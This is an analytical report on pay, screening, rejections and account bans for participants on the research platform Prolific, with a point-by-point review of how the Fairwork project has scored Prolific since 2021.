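# Pay, working conditions and fairness ratings on Prolific

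## How Prolific works and what it requires researchers to pay

Prolific is a British online platform where researchers and companies pay people to take part in studies. The work includes questionnaires, behavioural experiments and, increasingly, tasks that produce or check data for AI systems. Phelim Bradley, then a doctoral student in genomics at Oxford, co-founded it in 2014 after seeing social scientists there struggle to find enough respondents, according to Times Higher Education's *The Oxford student side hustle reshaping social science research* (2023). Prolific calls the people who take part "participants". The clients who post and pay for studies are researchers, whether they work at a university or an AI company.

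Prolific's first clients were academics. By its tenth anniversary, Bradley (2024) reported in *Celebrating a decade of innovation and community* that 35,000 researchers and 10,000 organisations had used the platform, and that AI developers were now using it to obtain training data at scale. The participant pool has grown quickly. Times Higher Education put it at 120,000 in July 2023, and Bradley at more than 150,000 active participants the following April. In *What's New*, a company product update, Osbourne (2026) reported over 245,000 people active in the previous 90 days, up 21.7% in a single quarter. More than 13,000 participants had by then passed Prolific's own assessment for AI evaluation work. Most of these figures come from the company, and "active" may not have meant the same thing each time.

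### One study, from posting to payment

A researcher builds the survey or experiment in outside software, pastes the link into Prolific, and chooses an audience using any of more than 300 filters. The researcher then estimates how long the study will take and sets a reward for each person who completes it.

Suppose an academic offers 100 participants £3 each for a 20-minute study, for a total of £300 in rewards. Prolific's *What is your pricing?* lists an additional fee of a third of rewards for universities and non-profits and about 43% for companies. The academic would pay £400 and a company roughly £429, plus any VAT on the fee. Each participant whose work the researcher approves gets the full £3. Prolific sets aside the whole cost from the researcher's balance when the study goes live.

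Participants who match the filters can reserve a place and begin. Each attempt is called a submission. Participants who finish wait for the researcher to review their submission. Prolific asks researchers to pay within a day or two if they can, but allows them 21 days, after which it automatically approves any submission they have not reviewed. It tells participants 22 days, to allow for time zones. When a submission is approved, the money goes into the participant's account, and they can withdraw it through PayPal. Participants are not paid for rejected submissions, and several rejections can count against their standing on the platform.

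Participants who return a submission, either by quitting partway or by withdrawing it after finishing, normally earn nothing. The same applies to those who exceed the study's maximum time, whose submissions are marked as timed out. Researchers may still choose to pay in both cases. Prolific's *Understanding your submission status* explains that some studies pay a share of the reward based on time spent. Researchers should also pay something to people they screen out after the study has begun.

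Prolific uses the researcher's time estimate to calculate the hourly rate that participants see before they accept a study, and to set the maximum time, which the researcher cannot change. A bad underestimate can therefore cut everyone's actual hourly pay and leave the slowest participants with nothing. Prolific acknowledges the second risk and asks researchers to manually approve timed-out submissions from participants who clearly tried to finish in good faith.

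### Why minimum-wage law usually does not apply

Prolific tells participants that they are independent contractors, not its employees, and that it acts only as a commercial agent arranging contracts between them and researchers. Participants keep their own records and pay their own tax.

This status matters in the UK because the minimum wage covers "workers", a wider group than employees, but not people who are genuinely self-employed. According to the government's guidance, *Eligibility for the minimum wage*, a person's status depends on how the arrangement operates in practice and not just on its label, and nobody can sign away the right to the minimum wage by contract. Several factors listed in the guidance suggest that Prolific participants are self-employed: they choose which studies to do and when, they can work for anyone else, and nobody owes them any work. At least one factor suggests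 the opposite, because self-employed people can often send a substitute, whereas Prolific verifies each participant's identity before showing them any studies. A tribunal could in principle disagree with the company, but on the face of it the case for self-employment is stronger.

US law similarly limits the federal minimum wage to employees, and the US government's *Minimum wage* guidance states that they are entitled to it even when paid a piece rate. Participants are therefore not covered by the minimum wage because they are contractors, rather than because they are paid a flat £3 or $4 per study. In practice, the only minimum pay most of them have is the one Prolific sets.

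### The hourly minimum and the median

Researchers must pay at least £6 or $8 an hour, and Prolific recommends at least £9 or $12. Since participants receive a fixed sum per study, Prolific has to convert that sum into an hourly figure, and it does so with the median completion time, the time taken by the participant in the middle when all of them are lined up from fastest to slowest:

effective hourly rate = reward × 60 ÷ median completion time in minutes

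The £3 study mentioned earlier, which is also the example Prolific gives researchers, pays £9 an hour at the estimated 20 minutes. If the median completion time is 30 minutes, the effective rate drops to £6 an hour, which is exactly the minimum, so the study still complies. A participant who needs 45 minutes earns £4 an hour but has no claim under the rule, because it applies to the study as a whole and not to each participant.

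About half of participants take longer than the median time, so when a study's effective rate is exactly the £6 minimum, about half of them earn less than £6 an hour. When the effective rate is £9, only participants who take more than one and a half times the median earn less than £6.

Prolific uses the median because extreme times would otherwise distort the figure, which is a fair point. If five people take 20, 25, 30, 35 and 240 minutes, the last probably left the study open while doing something else. The mean would be 70 minutes, and a £3 study would appear to pay £2.57 an hour, while the median would still be 30 minutes. But elapsed time does not show whether someone wandered off, reads slowly or has a poor connection, and the median discounts all three alike.

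A few studies offer a fixed reward for tasks spread over hours, days or weeks, and Prolific advises participants to read the description carefully before they agree. Others pay in proportion to the time participants spend actively on tasks, according to Prolific's *Dynamic rewards*. The research platform records that time, and Prolific warns participants not to calculate their expected pay from Prolific's own timer.

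### What happens when a study underpays

If the median time in the £3 study was 40 minutes, the effective rate would be £4.50 an hour and the researcher would have to act. Prolific shows an alert on the submissions page and sends an email. Once the researcher has approved one submission, or participants have filled half the places, the researcher can raise the reward to meet either the minimum or the rate first advertised. Meeting the minimum would take £4 per person, an extra £1, while meeting the advertised £9 an hour would take £6. People with approved submissions receive the difference as an adjustment payment, even if it is only a penny. The researcher may have to add money to cover this, since the original price did not include it. Researchers should not use discretionary bonuses to reach the minimum instead.

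Prolific is much less strict when a study's pay falls below the advertised rate but stays above the minimum. It shows the researcher an alert but sends no email, and it recommends a top-up without requiring one. Participants who accepted the study at £9 an hour can end up with £6 an hour and no top-up.

Prolific tells participants that researchers who do not comply "will have their accounts suspended" until they have put things right, but it tells researchers only that an account "might be temporarily frozen" after a reasonable time without a reply. The difference may simply be that one wording is older. I think it matters more that Prolific has no automatic step for underpayment, although it automatically approves unreviewed work after 21 days.

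Participants may then have to pursue the money themselves. Prolific asks them to report underpaying studies, and to message its chatbot if no adjustment has arrived within 22 days. It will then raise the issue with the researcher.

Participants' accounts of how well this works differ. In October 2025 an American who had used Prolific for five years described two underpaid studies in a review on SurveyPolice's *Prolific Reviews and Features*. She said she sent the researcher six messages and got no reply, then wrote twice to Prolific, which told her to discuss it with the researcher. She also spent about 15 minutes on a form before giving up. She reported 2,610 approved submissions and earnings of about £2,621 plus $197, or a little over £1 per study. Giving up is rational at those sums, because 15 minutes at the £6 hourly minimum is worth £1.50, more than many shortfalls.

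This one person's account doesn't show whether the median in those studies was below the floor or only her own pay was. A user of the *Prolific Academic Survey Alerts* thread on MoneySavingExpert, a British consumer forum, had the opposite experience. One study was estimated to take 7 to 10 minutes but seemed to need nearer 30, and she received the adjustment about three minutes in. She had already received one that day for another study, which took her 15 minutes instead of 7. The system can evidently work quickly, but neither account shows how often it does.

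### The minimum since 2014, and the legal minimum wage

Prolific has raised its minimum participant reward once, in April 2022, from the £5 or $6.50 in place since 2014 to £6 or $8. Haycraft Mee (2022) announced the rise in *We've increased the minimum participant reward*, citing the cost of living and calling the change long overdue. Prolific still listed the same minimum in November 2026.

Statutory minimum wages are a useful comparison, although they do not bind researchers who hire self-employed people. The British figures below come from the Low Pay Commission's *National Living Wage increases to £12.71 per hour* (2026), except those for next April, which come from *It's good to be flexible* (Cominetti, 2026). The American figures come from the US Department of Labor's *State Minimum Wage Laws*, as of July 2026.

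| Legal minimum | Per hour | Prolific's floor as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| UK, 21 and over, from April 2026 | £12.71 | 47% |
| UK, 18 to 20, from April 2026 | £10.85 | 55% |
| UK, 21 and over, from April 2027 | £13.21 | 45% |
| US federal | $7.25 | 110% |
| California | $16.90 | 47% |
| Washington state | $17.13 | 47% |

The British adult minimum wage will have gone up by a total of £1 after the rises of April 2026 and April 2027. Prolific's floor took eight years to go up by the same amount. In the United States, Prolific's $8 floor is above the legal minimum in the 20 states where the federal rate applies, but below it in the other 30 and in Washington, DC. Even the recommended $12 is below the minimum in 22 states. The recommended £9 is about 71% of the British adult rate.

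Prolific's defence is that it does not intend to be anyone's main source of income, as Haycraft Mee wrote, and that people typically earn more than the minimum rate. Prolific's *Promoting Participant wellbeing and engagement* reported an average of just over £12 or $15 an hour for 2023. Prolific also warns researchers that a very high reward may bias the sample, since poorer participants in particular may feel they have to take the study.

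The objection to a single pay floor is that it ignores local wages and rising prices. $8 buys much more in Mississippi than in Seattle, and because the floor isn't linked to inflation, it loses value every year that Prolific doesn't raise it. Fairwork's *Prolific (Cloudwork)* scorecard, from an Oxford project that rates platforms on working conditions, reserves one of its pay points for a local living wage after costs, a standard no uniform figure can meet everywhere.

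The 2023 average of £12 an hour is evidence against the claim that Prolific typically pays £6. It is less relevant to participants whose studies mostly pay near the minimum, because many studies could still pay £6, and Prolific gives the average without explaining how it calculated it. The point about main income explains why Prolific promises nobody a full week's work, but not why an hour of that work should pay less than half the British legal minimum. The concern about biased samples is a reason to avoid unusually high rewards, which a floor nearer the minimum wage would hardly create. Prolific itself suggests the national minimum wage to researchers as one possible guideline for setting pay.

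## Unpaid time, rejected work and account bans

Prolific's hourly minimum covers only the time participants spend in a study, and only if the researcher approves their submission. Many complaints concern screening questions that pay pennies, a shortage of studies, rejected work and account bans, none of which the minimum covers.

Most of the testimony comes from forums and review sites, where someone who has just lost an account has more reason to post than someone who was paid as usual. The posts are therefore good evidence of what can go wrong, but not of how often it does.

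### Screening before and during a study

New participants aren't paid to answer profile questions on topics such as age and politics. Prolific uses their answers for pre-screening, which means deciding which studies to show them, and this spares them many studies they couldn't have finished. A screen-out comes later, when someone has started a study and their answers to its opening questions show that they don't meet the researcher's criteria.

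In the help article that gave its average pay for 2023, Prolific told participants that it did not allow researchers to screen them out partway through a study, so they were always paid for their time. The policy changed in 2024. On 28 August, a MoneySavingExpert user posted an email in which Prolific announced new terms from 27 September. Researchers could now include screening questions, and would pay people they screened out in proportion to the time spent answering. Another user had already seen studies labelled this way, so the practice began shortly before the new terms took effect. One regular user disliked losing the assurance that she wouldn't be removed from a study after starting it. Another pointed out that other survey sites pay nothing for a screen-out.

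Prolific's filters don't cover every trait a researcher might need, such as taking omega-3 supplements, an example from Prolific's own instructions. In these cases, the researcher puts a screening question at the start of the study and sets a fixed payment for people who don't match, which Prolific pays automatically. The minimum is £0.10 or $0.14 for screening that takes one minute or less, and the researcher can't change the amount after publishing the study.

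Ten pence for a one-minute screener works out at £6 an hour, Prolific's minimum hourly rate. If the screener takes two minutes, a participant who fails it earns the equivalent of £3 an hour. The instructions set the 10p minimum for screeners of up to a minute, but Prolific's payment guide for researchers gives the same minimum with no time limit. A researcher who read only the guide could pay 10p for a five-minute screener and think that was allowed.

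Some participants still receive no pay. Researchers may repeat a pre-screening question to check that the answer matches the participant's profile, and ask anyone whose answer differs to return the study, normally without pay. The check is meant to catch people who give false information to get into more studies, which *Software Engineering User Study Recruitment on Prolific* (2022) warns may happen. But it also catches people whose circumstances have changed since they filled in the profile.

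Prolific hasn't fully updated its rules either. Its page *Why was my submission rejected?* tells participants that Prolific doesn't allow screening on criteria outside its own filters, but a few lines later describes the approved way to do it.

Screen-outs are more common when researchers want unusual participants. In *Work that Counts, and Work that Doesn't*, Adamo and Cantarella (2026) screened out 169 (about 9%) of the 1,835 people who took part in their study without withdrawing, because they had the wrong kind of phone or no recent activity on online work platforms. A study of omega-3 users might screen out half of its participants.

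### Too few studies, and the time spent looking

Prolific offers a study's places to all eligible participants, who compete for them. When someone returns a submission or times out, their place reopens. Prolific warns researchers that many people may then receive a notification for only a few places.

Prolific's recruitment page *Get paid to change the world* advertises a new task every two minutes, or 720 a day. Prolific has about 245,000 active participants, so tasks would need about 340 places on average for everyone to get one a day. Many participants won't want a task every day, but nobody is eligible for all 720.

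Prolific limits its participant pool with a waitlist. According to *We recently went viral on TikTok* (Charalambides, 2021), a TikTok video recommending the site as a side hustle in July 2021 drew over 4 million views and about 30,000 new participants, mostly young women. That October, Charalambides announced that newcomers would have to wait, so that everyone could take part in "a meaningful number of studies" (*We're introducing a waitlist for new participants*, 2021).

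Prolific's *What is the sign-up waitlist?* explains that people are invited according to the demographics and expertise researchers currently need, not in order of sign-up, so some wait hours and others months or longer. After 22 months, Prolific emails those still waiting to ask whether they want to keep their place. Selective invitations may stop the pool from filling up with people few researchers want, but they do not guarantee steady work for those admitted.

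Two forum users, Crimson and yupiteru (2022), reported trouble getting access to studies. One had been on the waitlist for six months. The other was already a participant but saw no studies on some days, and on others found them full even when clicking straight away. In October 2025, a MoneySavingExpert user got an error message each time they tried to enter an AI study over the course of an evening, though another user suspected a fault in the study itself.

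Time spent looking for studies lowers a participant's hourly pay, and Prolific's minimum rate doesn't account for it. For example, a participant who does 60 minutes of studies at £9 an hour and spends another 30 minutes looking for them would earn £9 for 90 minutes, or £6 an hour. If the studies paid the £6 minimum, the participant would earn £4 an hour.

The best-known measurement of this effect comes from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an older and larger marketplace for small online tasks. Toxtli, Suri and Savage (2021), in *Quantifying the Invisible Labor in Crowd Work*, studied the time workers spent on unpaid chores such as finding tasks, messaging clients and managing payments. Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022) report in *CrowdWorkSheets* that counting this time cut the median wage from $3.76 an hour to $2.83, a fall of a quarter. They also cite an estimate of 18 unpaid minutes for every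 paid hour of crowd work. Neither figure necessarily applies to Prolific, because Mechanical Turk sets no minimum hourly rate and its workers may spend more or less time searching for tasks.

There seems to be no equivalent measurement for Prolific. The closest is a survey by Adamo and Cantarella, who asked 1,632 British participants about the most recent week they had worked on the platform. On average, participants remembered working 9.05 hours and earning £23.87, or £2.64 an hour. They expected to earn £16.99 in 2.29 hours, or £7.42 an hour, in an imagined session with no breaks or waiting.

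The reported hours are too uncertain to attribute the whole difference to searching. Participants could look up their earnings but not their hours, because Prolific doesn't log individual working time. The 1,377 who checked their earnings had remembered them fairly well (£23.26 on average, against a true £22.01). A few people who reported very long weeks also raised the average number of hours. Since £2.64 is so far below the minimum, either the nine hours include a good deal of waiting or people overestimated them. Prolific could help to settle this, since it gave the researchers weekly averages for hours of activity and hourly pay across all active participants.

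### Rejected work

Prolific's *Who should I reject?* allows researchers to refuse payment if a participant:

- skipped a crucial question that the survey software had marked as compulsory
- failed the attention checks
- made obviously little effort, such as typing gibberish when asked for a paragraph
- finished exceptionally fast
- failed an authenticity check, which looks for answers written by AI or copied from elsewhere.

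Prolific does not allow researchers to reject participants for being slow, scoring badly on a test, hitting a technical fault they didn't cause, or entering the wrong completion code.

Prolific's *Why do you need checks in your study?* sets out the rules for attention checks. A check can give an explicit instruction ("click 'Strongly disagree' for this question") or offer a statement that nobody could sincerely endorse, such as swimming across the Atlantic to work every day. It can't rely on memory, small print or prior knowledge. In a study of five minutes or longer, researchers can reject participants only if they fail at least two checks, while in a shorter study one failure is enough. Researchers can't reject anyone for failing comprehension checks, which test whether participants have understood the instructions. Participants get at least two attempts at these, and the researcher should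 ask those who still fail to return the study.

The rule on speed is harder to apply. Researchers may reject people for speed only if their time is three standard deviations below the mean (the standard deviation measures how spread out the times are). But a few very slow participants can make that impossible. If 97 people take 20 minutes and three leave the study open for 200, the mean is 25.4 minutes and the standard deviation is about 31. The cutoff is then about minus 67 minutes, so researchers could not reject anyone under this rule. Prolific describes a different test to participants, saying that it flags times "unrealistically below the median". It can also reject very fast submissions automatically.

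A participant whose submission is rejected loses the reward and gets a lower Prolific Score, which may keep them out of later studies. Prolific also removes people who have too many rejections. Prolific's *How do I reject or return a submission?* explains that this is why the platform limits, by default, how many submissions a researcher can reject in each study. In a forum discussion involving MollyR and olliebean, one user guessed that the threshold for a ban is somewhere between 5% and 10% of submissions. If that is right, newcomers are most at risk, because one rejection is 5% of 20 submissions but only 0.2% of 500.

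Participants who think a rejection is wrong should first message the researcher. If that fails, they can open a dispute through Prolific's chatbot, and Prolific may mediate or overturn the decision. One MoneySavingExpert user messaged a researcher about a study in early June 2024, got no reply, and found the submission rejected about three weeks later. The user appealed, and two months later, in late August, Prolific changed the submission to "returned" and paid £1.

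Any one submission seems unlikely to be rejected. Adamo and Cantarella rejected 16 people out of 1,835, or 0.9%. The experienced Prolific participants in *Creativity on Paid Crowdsourcing Platforms* (2020) had an average of 259 approved studies and 1.5 rejections. That sample excludes anyone Prolific had already removed for too many rejections, so the true rate is probably higher. Even at a low rate, most people who complete many studies will eventually have one rejected. If the average of 1.5 rejections each were spread at random, more than three quarters of participants would have had at least one. This helps explain the finding, cited by Díaz and colleagues, that 94% of crowdworkers have had work rejected or gone unpaid.

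Researchers have good reasons for wanting this power, since careless answers add noise to a study and fabricated ones can ruin it. AI has made fabrication much easier, and Prolific now competes on its ability to prevent it. Under Prolific's *100 Human Campaign Terms and Conditions*, a researcher receives credits worth twice the reward, plus fees, for any participant whom Prolific's checks flag as an AI agent. An honest participant who writes in a stiff, generic style has reason to worry about these checks. Prolific asks researchers to read a flagged answer in context, consider any explanation and refer doubtful cases to its support team.

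### Whether to pay people who drop out

Participants who quit a study partway normally earn nothing. Benbunan-Fich argues in *To Pay or Not to Pay* (2023) that this is fair. She writes mainly about Mechanical Turk, where one pair of researchers lost 20% to 30% of participants in their own studies. Her argument covers only people who choose to leave, and she treats failed screening and technical faults separately.

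In her view, researchers pay for data, and an incomplete response usually gives them none they can use. Withholding the reward isn't coercion, because the researcher has made an offer and the participant can leave, losing only the time already spent. Partial payment would also be open to abuse. A flat fee would reward people for signing up and leaving at once, and payment by the minute would reward them for idling. Payment by progress is harder to exploit, but the researcher has to build milestones into the survey.

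Her main practical point is about the cost of paying people who drop out. A researcher with £300 who pays £3 per completed study can buy 100 complete responses if dropouts get nothing. If a quarter of those who start drop out, paying each dropout £1 adds 33p to the cost of each complete response. The same budget then buys 90, which is a real but manageable loss.

Benbunan-Fich's argument depends on two conditions she states: researchers pay at least the equivalent of the applicable minimum wage, and they describe the time and effort accurately. A British study that pays Prolific's £6 minimum doesn't meet the first condition. If a study advertised as 10 minutes takes 30, it doesn't meet the second, and participants who drop out are leaving because of the researcher's mistake. Her argument is sound for someone who gets bored halfway through a well-paid, accurately described survey, but much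 weaker for the badly estimated studies that participants complain about, where some payment for the time already spent seems fair. She also concedes that paying only for completion may encourage people to rush.

### Account holds and bans

Prolific can put an account on hold, which stops the participant from taking studies, and can then make the decision permanent. Prolific's *Why is my participant account on hold?* lists many triggers, including:

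- using a VPN, which hides a person's location, or being in a different country from the one on the account
- holding several accounts, or sharing a PayPal account with another participant
- failing an identity check
- collecting many rejections
- using AI or other automation to complete studies without permission.

Researchers can also report participants they suspect. Prolific explained in *Why participants get banned* (Croissant, 2021) that it reviews these reports before deciding on a ban.

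Some of these triggers can catch people who have done nothing wrong. A workplace, university or public Wi-Fi network may use a VPN without the participant knowing, and Prolific's *PEC-AB-0003 error* warns that detecting one leads to an automatic hold. Speeding brings a milder penalty at first. Prolific issues a warning, then blocks new studies for an hour, with no appeal. Only repeated problems after that can lead to a permanent suspension, according to Prolific's *Why is my participant account temporarily restricted from accessing studies?*

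Participants whose accounts are on hold can still withdraw their balance, even if it is below the usual £6 or $6 minimum, and can collect rewards for pending submissions if researchers approve them. In December 2024 a British reviewer on SurveyPolice reported that she hadn't been able to withdraw a cleared balance since late October, even though Prolific hadn't banned her. Prolific had told her that a technical problem was affecting many participants.

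Participants can appeal through the chatbot or, preferably, by replying to the email announcing the hold. A member of staff reviews the account, which can take four weeks or longer. If Prolific upholds its decision, they cannot appeal again.

Prolific has published one figure on mistaken bans. Croissant reported that the company had about 140,000 active participants in January 2021 and lifted 133 bans in an average three-month period, and he concluded that its checks were "pretty accurate". These figures don't support that conclusion, because he didn't say how many people Prolific banned. If it banned 500, it reversed more than a quarter of its decisions, but if it banned 20,000, it reversed fewer than 1%. The 133 also leaves out honest people who never appealed or whose appeals failed. Croissant acknowledged that Prolific's strict list of trusted internet providers was shutting out some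 good participants who used smaller providers.

Even a very accurate check can flag a lot of honest people when fraud is rare. Suppose 1,000 out of 100,000 participants are fraudulent, and a check catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging just 1% of honest participants. It flags 950 fraudsters and 990 honest people, so slightly more than half of those flagged are innocent. In general:

share of flagged people who are honest = honest people flagged ÷ (honest people flagged + fraudsters flagged)

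If 10% of participants were fraudulent, the same check would flag 9,500 fraudsters and 900 honest people, so only about 9% of those flagged would be innocent. These numbers are invented, and Prolific's real ones could be much better or worse. But they show how a low error rate per participant can still produce many justified complaints, and why careful human review matters before a ban becomes final.

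Prolific makes that review harder for honest participants by refusing to tell them why it put their account on hold, so they have to guess what to deny. It has a serious reason for this, since fraudsters could use the explanation to avoid the next check. The VPN error is a partial exception, because participants can see from the code what Prolific detected, and someone on an office network can explain that at once.

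## How Fairwork has scored Prolific

Fairwork has scored Prolific four times since 2021 on how fairly it treats participants. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute and the WZB Berlin Social Science Center run the project, and its funders include the German Federal Ministry for Economic Cooperation and Development. Fairwork (2025) states that no platform or other company paid for the ratings. Fairwork now offers audits and certification to AI companies that buy data work, so it has a reason to want its standards widely adopted, but no obvious reason to favour Prolific.

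Fairwork calls participants "workers", and uses "cloudwork" for platform work that people can do anywhere with an internet connection. Cloudwork includes freelance translation and design as well as surveys and data labelling, so Fairwork ranks Prolific alongside some very different businesses.

### How a score is made

Fairwork scores platforms on five principles: fair pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. Each principle has two thresholds worth one point each, and a platform can earn the second point only if it already has the first. In 2025, Appen, a large data-labelling company, showed Fairwork a minimum-wage policy, which falls under the second pay threshold. It got no credit for the policy because it hadn't met the first threshold, on paying for all completed work.

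Fairwork's researchers read the platform's contracts and public policies, ask its managers for documents, and survey people who work on it. If the managers won't take part, Fairwork relies on the contracts, policies and survey. The core team agrees on a score, which colleagues from Oxford and from Fairwork's country teams then review.

Fairwork awards a point only when it has clear evidence that a platform meets every condition of a threshold, so a missing point doesn't prove that the platform fell short. Amazon Mechanical Turk scored zero, for example, but may still meet some of the ten thresholds.

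### Prolific's points in each round

Fairwork's first cloudwork ratings, announced in June 2021 (Howson, Johnston and colleagues, 2021), gave Prolific 5 out of 10 (Fairwork, *Work in the Planetary Labour Market*, 2021). Fairwork (2022) raised the score to 7, the highest that year. Fairwork (2023) returned it to 5, and it was still 5 in 2025. As of August 2026, Fairwork's page on Prolific showed no later round.

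| Threshold | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on time and for all completed work | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| At least the local minimum wage | – | – | – | – |
| Limits on precarity and overwork | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Limits on health and safety risks | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clear terms and conditions | – | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Contracts that match how people really work | – | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Due process for decisions affecting workers | 1 | 1 | – | – |
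| Equity in management | 1 | 1 | – | – |
| Representation and freedom of association | – | – | – | – |
| Collective governance or bargaining | – | – | – | – |
| **Total** | **5** | **7** | **5** | **5** |
| **Rank** | joint 3rd of 17 | 1st of 15 | joint 1st of 15 | 6th of 16 |

Fairwork gave Prolific the point for pay because the platform collects money from researchers in advance and has procedures against unfair rejections. By 2022 these procedures included formal sanctions for researchers who repeatedly break its rules. Prolific first warns them, then puts their accounts on hold, and can finally ban them.

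For health and safety, Fairwork cited Prolific's content standards, its privacy policy and its rule that a research ethics body must approve studies. The precarity point covers whether a platform manages the supply of work and workers. In 2021 Fairwork gave it to three platforms, including Prolific, where survey respondents reported relatively little unpaid time or shortage of jobs. In 2022 and 2023 it cited Prolific's waitlist.

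Prolific earned both contract points in 2022. It had begun giving participants 30 days' notice of changes to their terms and had added a short explanation in plain language. Fairwork also found that Prolific didn't stop participants from working elsewhere, let them refuse studies without harm to their standing, and encouraged researchers to explain how they would use the answers.

Fairwork had relaxed that last condition. In 2021 platforms had to require clients to make a good-faith effort to explain the purpose of a job, but from 2022 they only had to encourage it, although Fairwork noted that its revised principles had raised some other thresholds. Prolific was ineligible for the second point in 2021 because it hadn't earned the first, so it might have met the older condition too.

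### The minimum-wage point

Prolific has never received the second pay point. In 2022 Fairwork welcomed the higher pay floor but withheld the point because the floor doesn't vary with the minimum wage where each participant lives. Fairwork's scorecard and a summary table in its 2025 report describe this point as a living wage, but the detailed criteria require only the local minimum wage, which is a lower standard.

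For people paid by the task, Fairwork first works out a fair rate for each type of task:

fair rate per task = local minimum wage ÷ (average tasks completed per hour ÷ 1.2)

Dividing by 1.2 allows for less experienced people, who work more slowly. At least 85% of workers must then earn more than the fair rate.

The average participant could finish three 20-minute studies in an hour, which the formula reduces to 2.5. In Britain, dividing the £12.71 minimum wage by 2.5 gives a fair rate of £5.08 per study. Prolific's floor is £2, and its recommended rate is £3. Under the US federal minimum wage, the fair rate is $2.90 and Prolific's floor is $2.67, so the floor falls slightly short of the fair rate even in states where it exceeds the legal minimum.

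A platform can pass without a formal minimum-wage policy by submitting earnings data. The Italian translation company Translated got the point in 2025 by showing that most of its workers earned more than their local minimum. Prolific also has earnings records, but Fairwork doesn't report whether Prolific submitted any. The average hourly pay Prolific has published wouldn't be enough, since an average doesn't show what the lowest-paid 15% earn.

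### The lost management points

Prolific's score fell from 7 to 5 in 2023 because it lost both management points, and Fairwork didn't explain why. Fairwork's scorecard explains only the points a platform earned. The 2023 report names the platforms that met the due-process threshold but doesn't discuss why the others missed it.

Because Prolific lost the first management point, it automatically lost the second. It might have lost the second anyway, because no platform received it that year. Fairwork found that Prolific had an anti-discrimination policy, but that no platform could show it would consult workers before making major changes to how it allocates work.

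Prolific's failure to earn the first point is harder to explain. To earn it, a platform must offer contact with a human representative, explain every rejection and account block, and provide an appeal process that is easy to use and open to people who have lost access. Prolific refuses to tell participants why it has put their accounts on hold, which seems to conflict with the requirement to explain blocks. But the 2022 criteria already included that requirement, and Prolific passed. The only change Fairwork made to the relevant wording in 2023 was from "all punitive actions" to "all actions". It changed the wording back in 2025, but Prolific still didn't get the point.

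The results for other platforms suggest a different explanation. Seven platforms had the due-process point in 2022. Fairwork scored five of them again in 2023 (Appen, Clickworker, Prolific, Remotasks and Workana), and all five lost it. Appen lost it in the same round that it reported making its appeals easier. Four platforms that had lacked the point in 2022 gained it in 2023, as did two newcomers, and all six still had it in 2025.

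Some of those gains followed real changes, such as SoyFreelancer's decision to document its appeals process. But the five earlier holders probably didn't all get worse within a year. Fairwork probably began to read the criteria differently or ask for different evidence, although it hasn't said so. The 2023 score is therefore weak evidence that Prolific treated participants less fairly than in 2022.

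### The changes Fairwork credited in 2025

Fairwork credited eight platforms with 56 changes between the 2023 and 2025 rounds, five of them at Prolific:

- new ways of telling participants about studies, including emails and browser extensions, to reduce the time they spend searching
- payment for pre-screening assessments
- health and safety guidance that covers all studies and all participants
- disciplinary rules that explain what can lead to a penalty
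- a clearer appeals process, with its own help article and the option to appeal through a contact form or chatbot.

None of these changes raised Prolific's score. Prolific already had both points for conditions, and the last two changes weren't enough to regain the point for due process. That is consistent with the problem over account holds, since a participant can't learn from a general list of possible offences which one Prolific suspects.

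Fairwork wrote that paying for pre-screening assessments ensures that they involve no unpaid labour. That claim is too generous if it covers all screening, because some screening is still unpaid.

Prolific still has no representation point. The first point requires a platform to let workers organise freely, and to give them either an independent representative in disputes or an independent system for resolving them. Prolific mediates disputes itself. ComeUp, a French freelance platform, and Elharefa, an Egyptian one, both gained this point in 2025 after adding statements on freedom of association to their terms, so Prolific could probably make progress towards it with little effort. No platform has received the second representation point in any of the four rounds.

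### Other platforms used for AI data

Prolific has had the highest score in every round among the platforms in this table, all of which supply data work for AI.

| Platform | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific | 5 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Appen | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Remotasks | not scored | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Clickworker | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Amazon Mechanical Turk | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Microworkers | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

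In 2025 Prolific scored higher than Appen on guaranteed payment and on both contract thresholds. Unlike Prolific, Appen earned the first representation point, because its modern slavery policy recognises freedom of association. Clickworker's only point was for guaranteed payment.

Prolific dropped from joint first to sixth in 2025 with exactly the same points as in 2023, because other platforms moved above it. ComeUp and Terawork, which had tied with it, rose to 8 and 7, and Elharefa rose from 1 to 8. Translated and Creative Words, two translation companies that Fairwork had previously scored in a separate set of ratings, joined the table with 8 and 7.

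These rankings matter most to organisations that sign the Fairwork Pledge. Supporters promise to back fairer platform work publicly and tell their staff about it, while partners commit to changing their own practices, for example by choosing better-rated platforms where possible. Fairwork suggests that charities could go further and use only platforms that score at least 7 or otherwise comply with its principles. It also expects university ethics committees to become more involved in these decisions.

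Prolific would have met the 7-point standard in 2022 but hasn't since. None of the five platforms that met it in 2025 specialises in recruiting research participants. A university that applied the standard strictly would have to stop using Prolific and would have no obvious replacement, since Mechanical Turk scored 0 compared with Prolific's 5. The partners' commitment to better-rated platforms is more practical, and it favours Prolific.

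### Written policy and actual practice

A platform can often gain points by changing its documents. In 2021 three platforms, including Prolific, met the due-process threshold by adding information about appeals to their websites in response to Fairwork's feedback. Workana, a Latin American freelance platform, received the minimum-wage point that year for a new policy of removing jobs that paid too little, though Fairwork acknowledged that it didn't yet know how Workana would carry out the policy.

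Elharefa's rise in 2025 is the clearest example. It made 14 changes, most of them to its terms, and gained seven points. Fairwork wrote that it still needed to verify whether workers would benefit in practice. In an interview in the same report, an Egyptian student complained of late or missing payments on the platforms he used, and named Elharefa as one without effective dispute resolution. Elharefa still received the due-process point, though he may have been describing the period before the changes.

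Fairwork defends rewarding written rules by arguing that workers can use them to hold a platform to account. This is a good argument when the rule is specific, as when a participant in an underpaid study can point to Prolific's pay floor. The argument is weaker for the precarity point, because Fairwork does not require a platform to make a minimum amount of work available. Prolific can earn the point with a waitlist and better alerts even if many participants still find few studies.

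### What the worker surveys can show

The 2025 survey had 776 respondents in 100 countries, all with at least a month's experience on their platform. Fairwork says its surveys aren't meant to be representative. It uses them to understand how the work is done and to check whether platforms follow their own policies. It still publishes averages for all platforms combined, which are easy to mistake for findings about each one.

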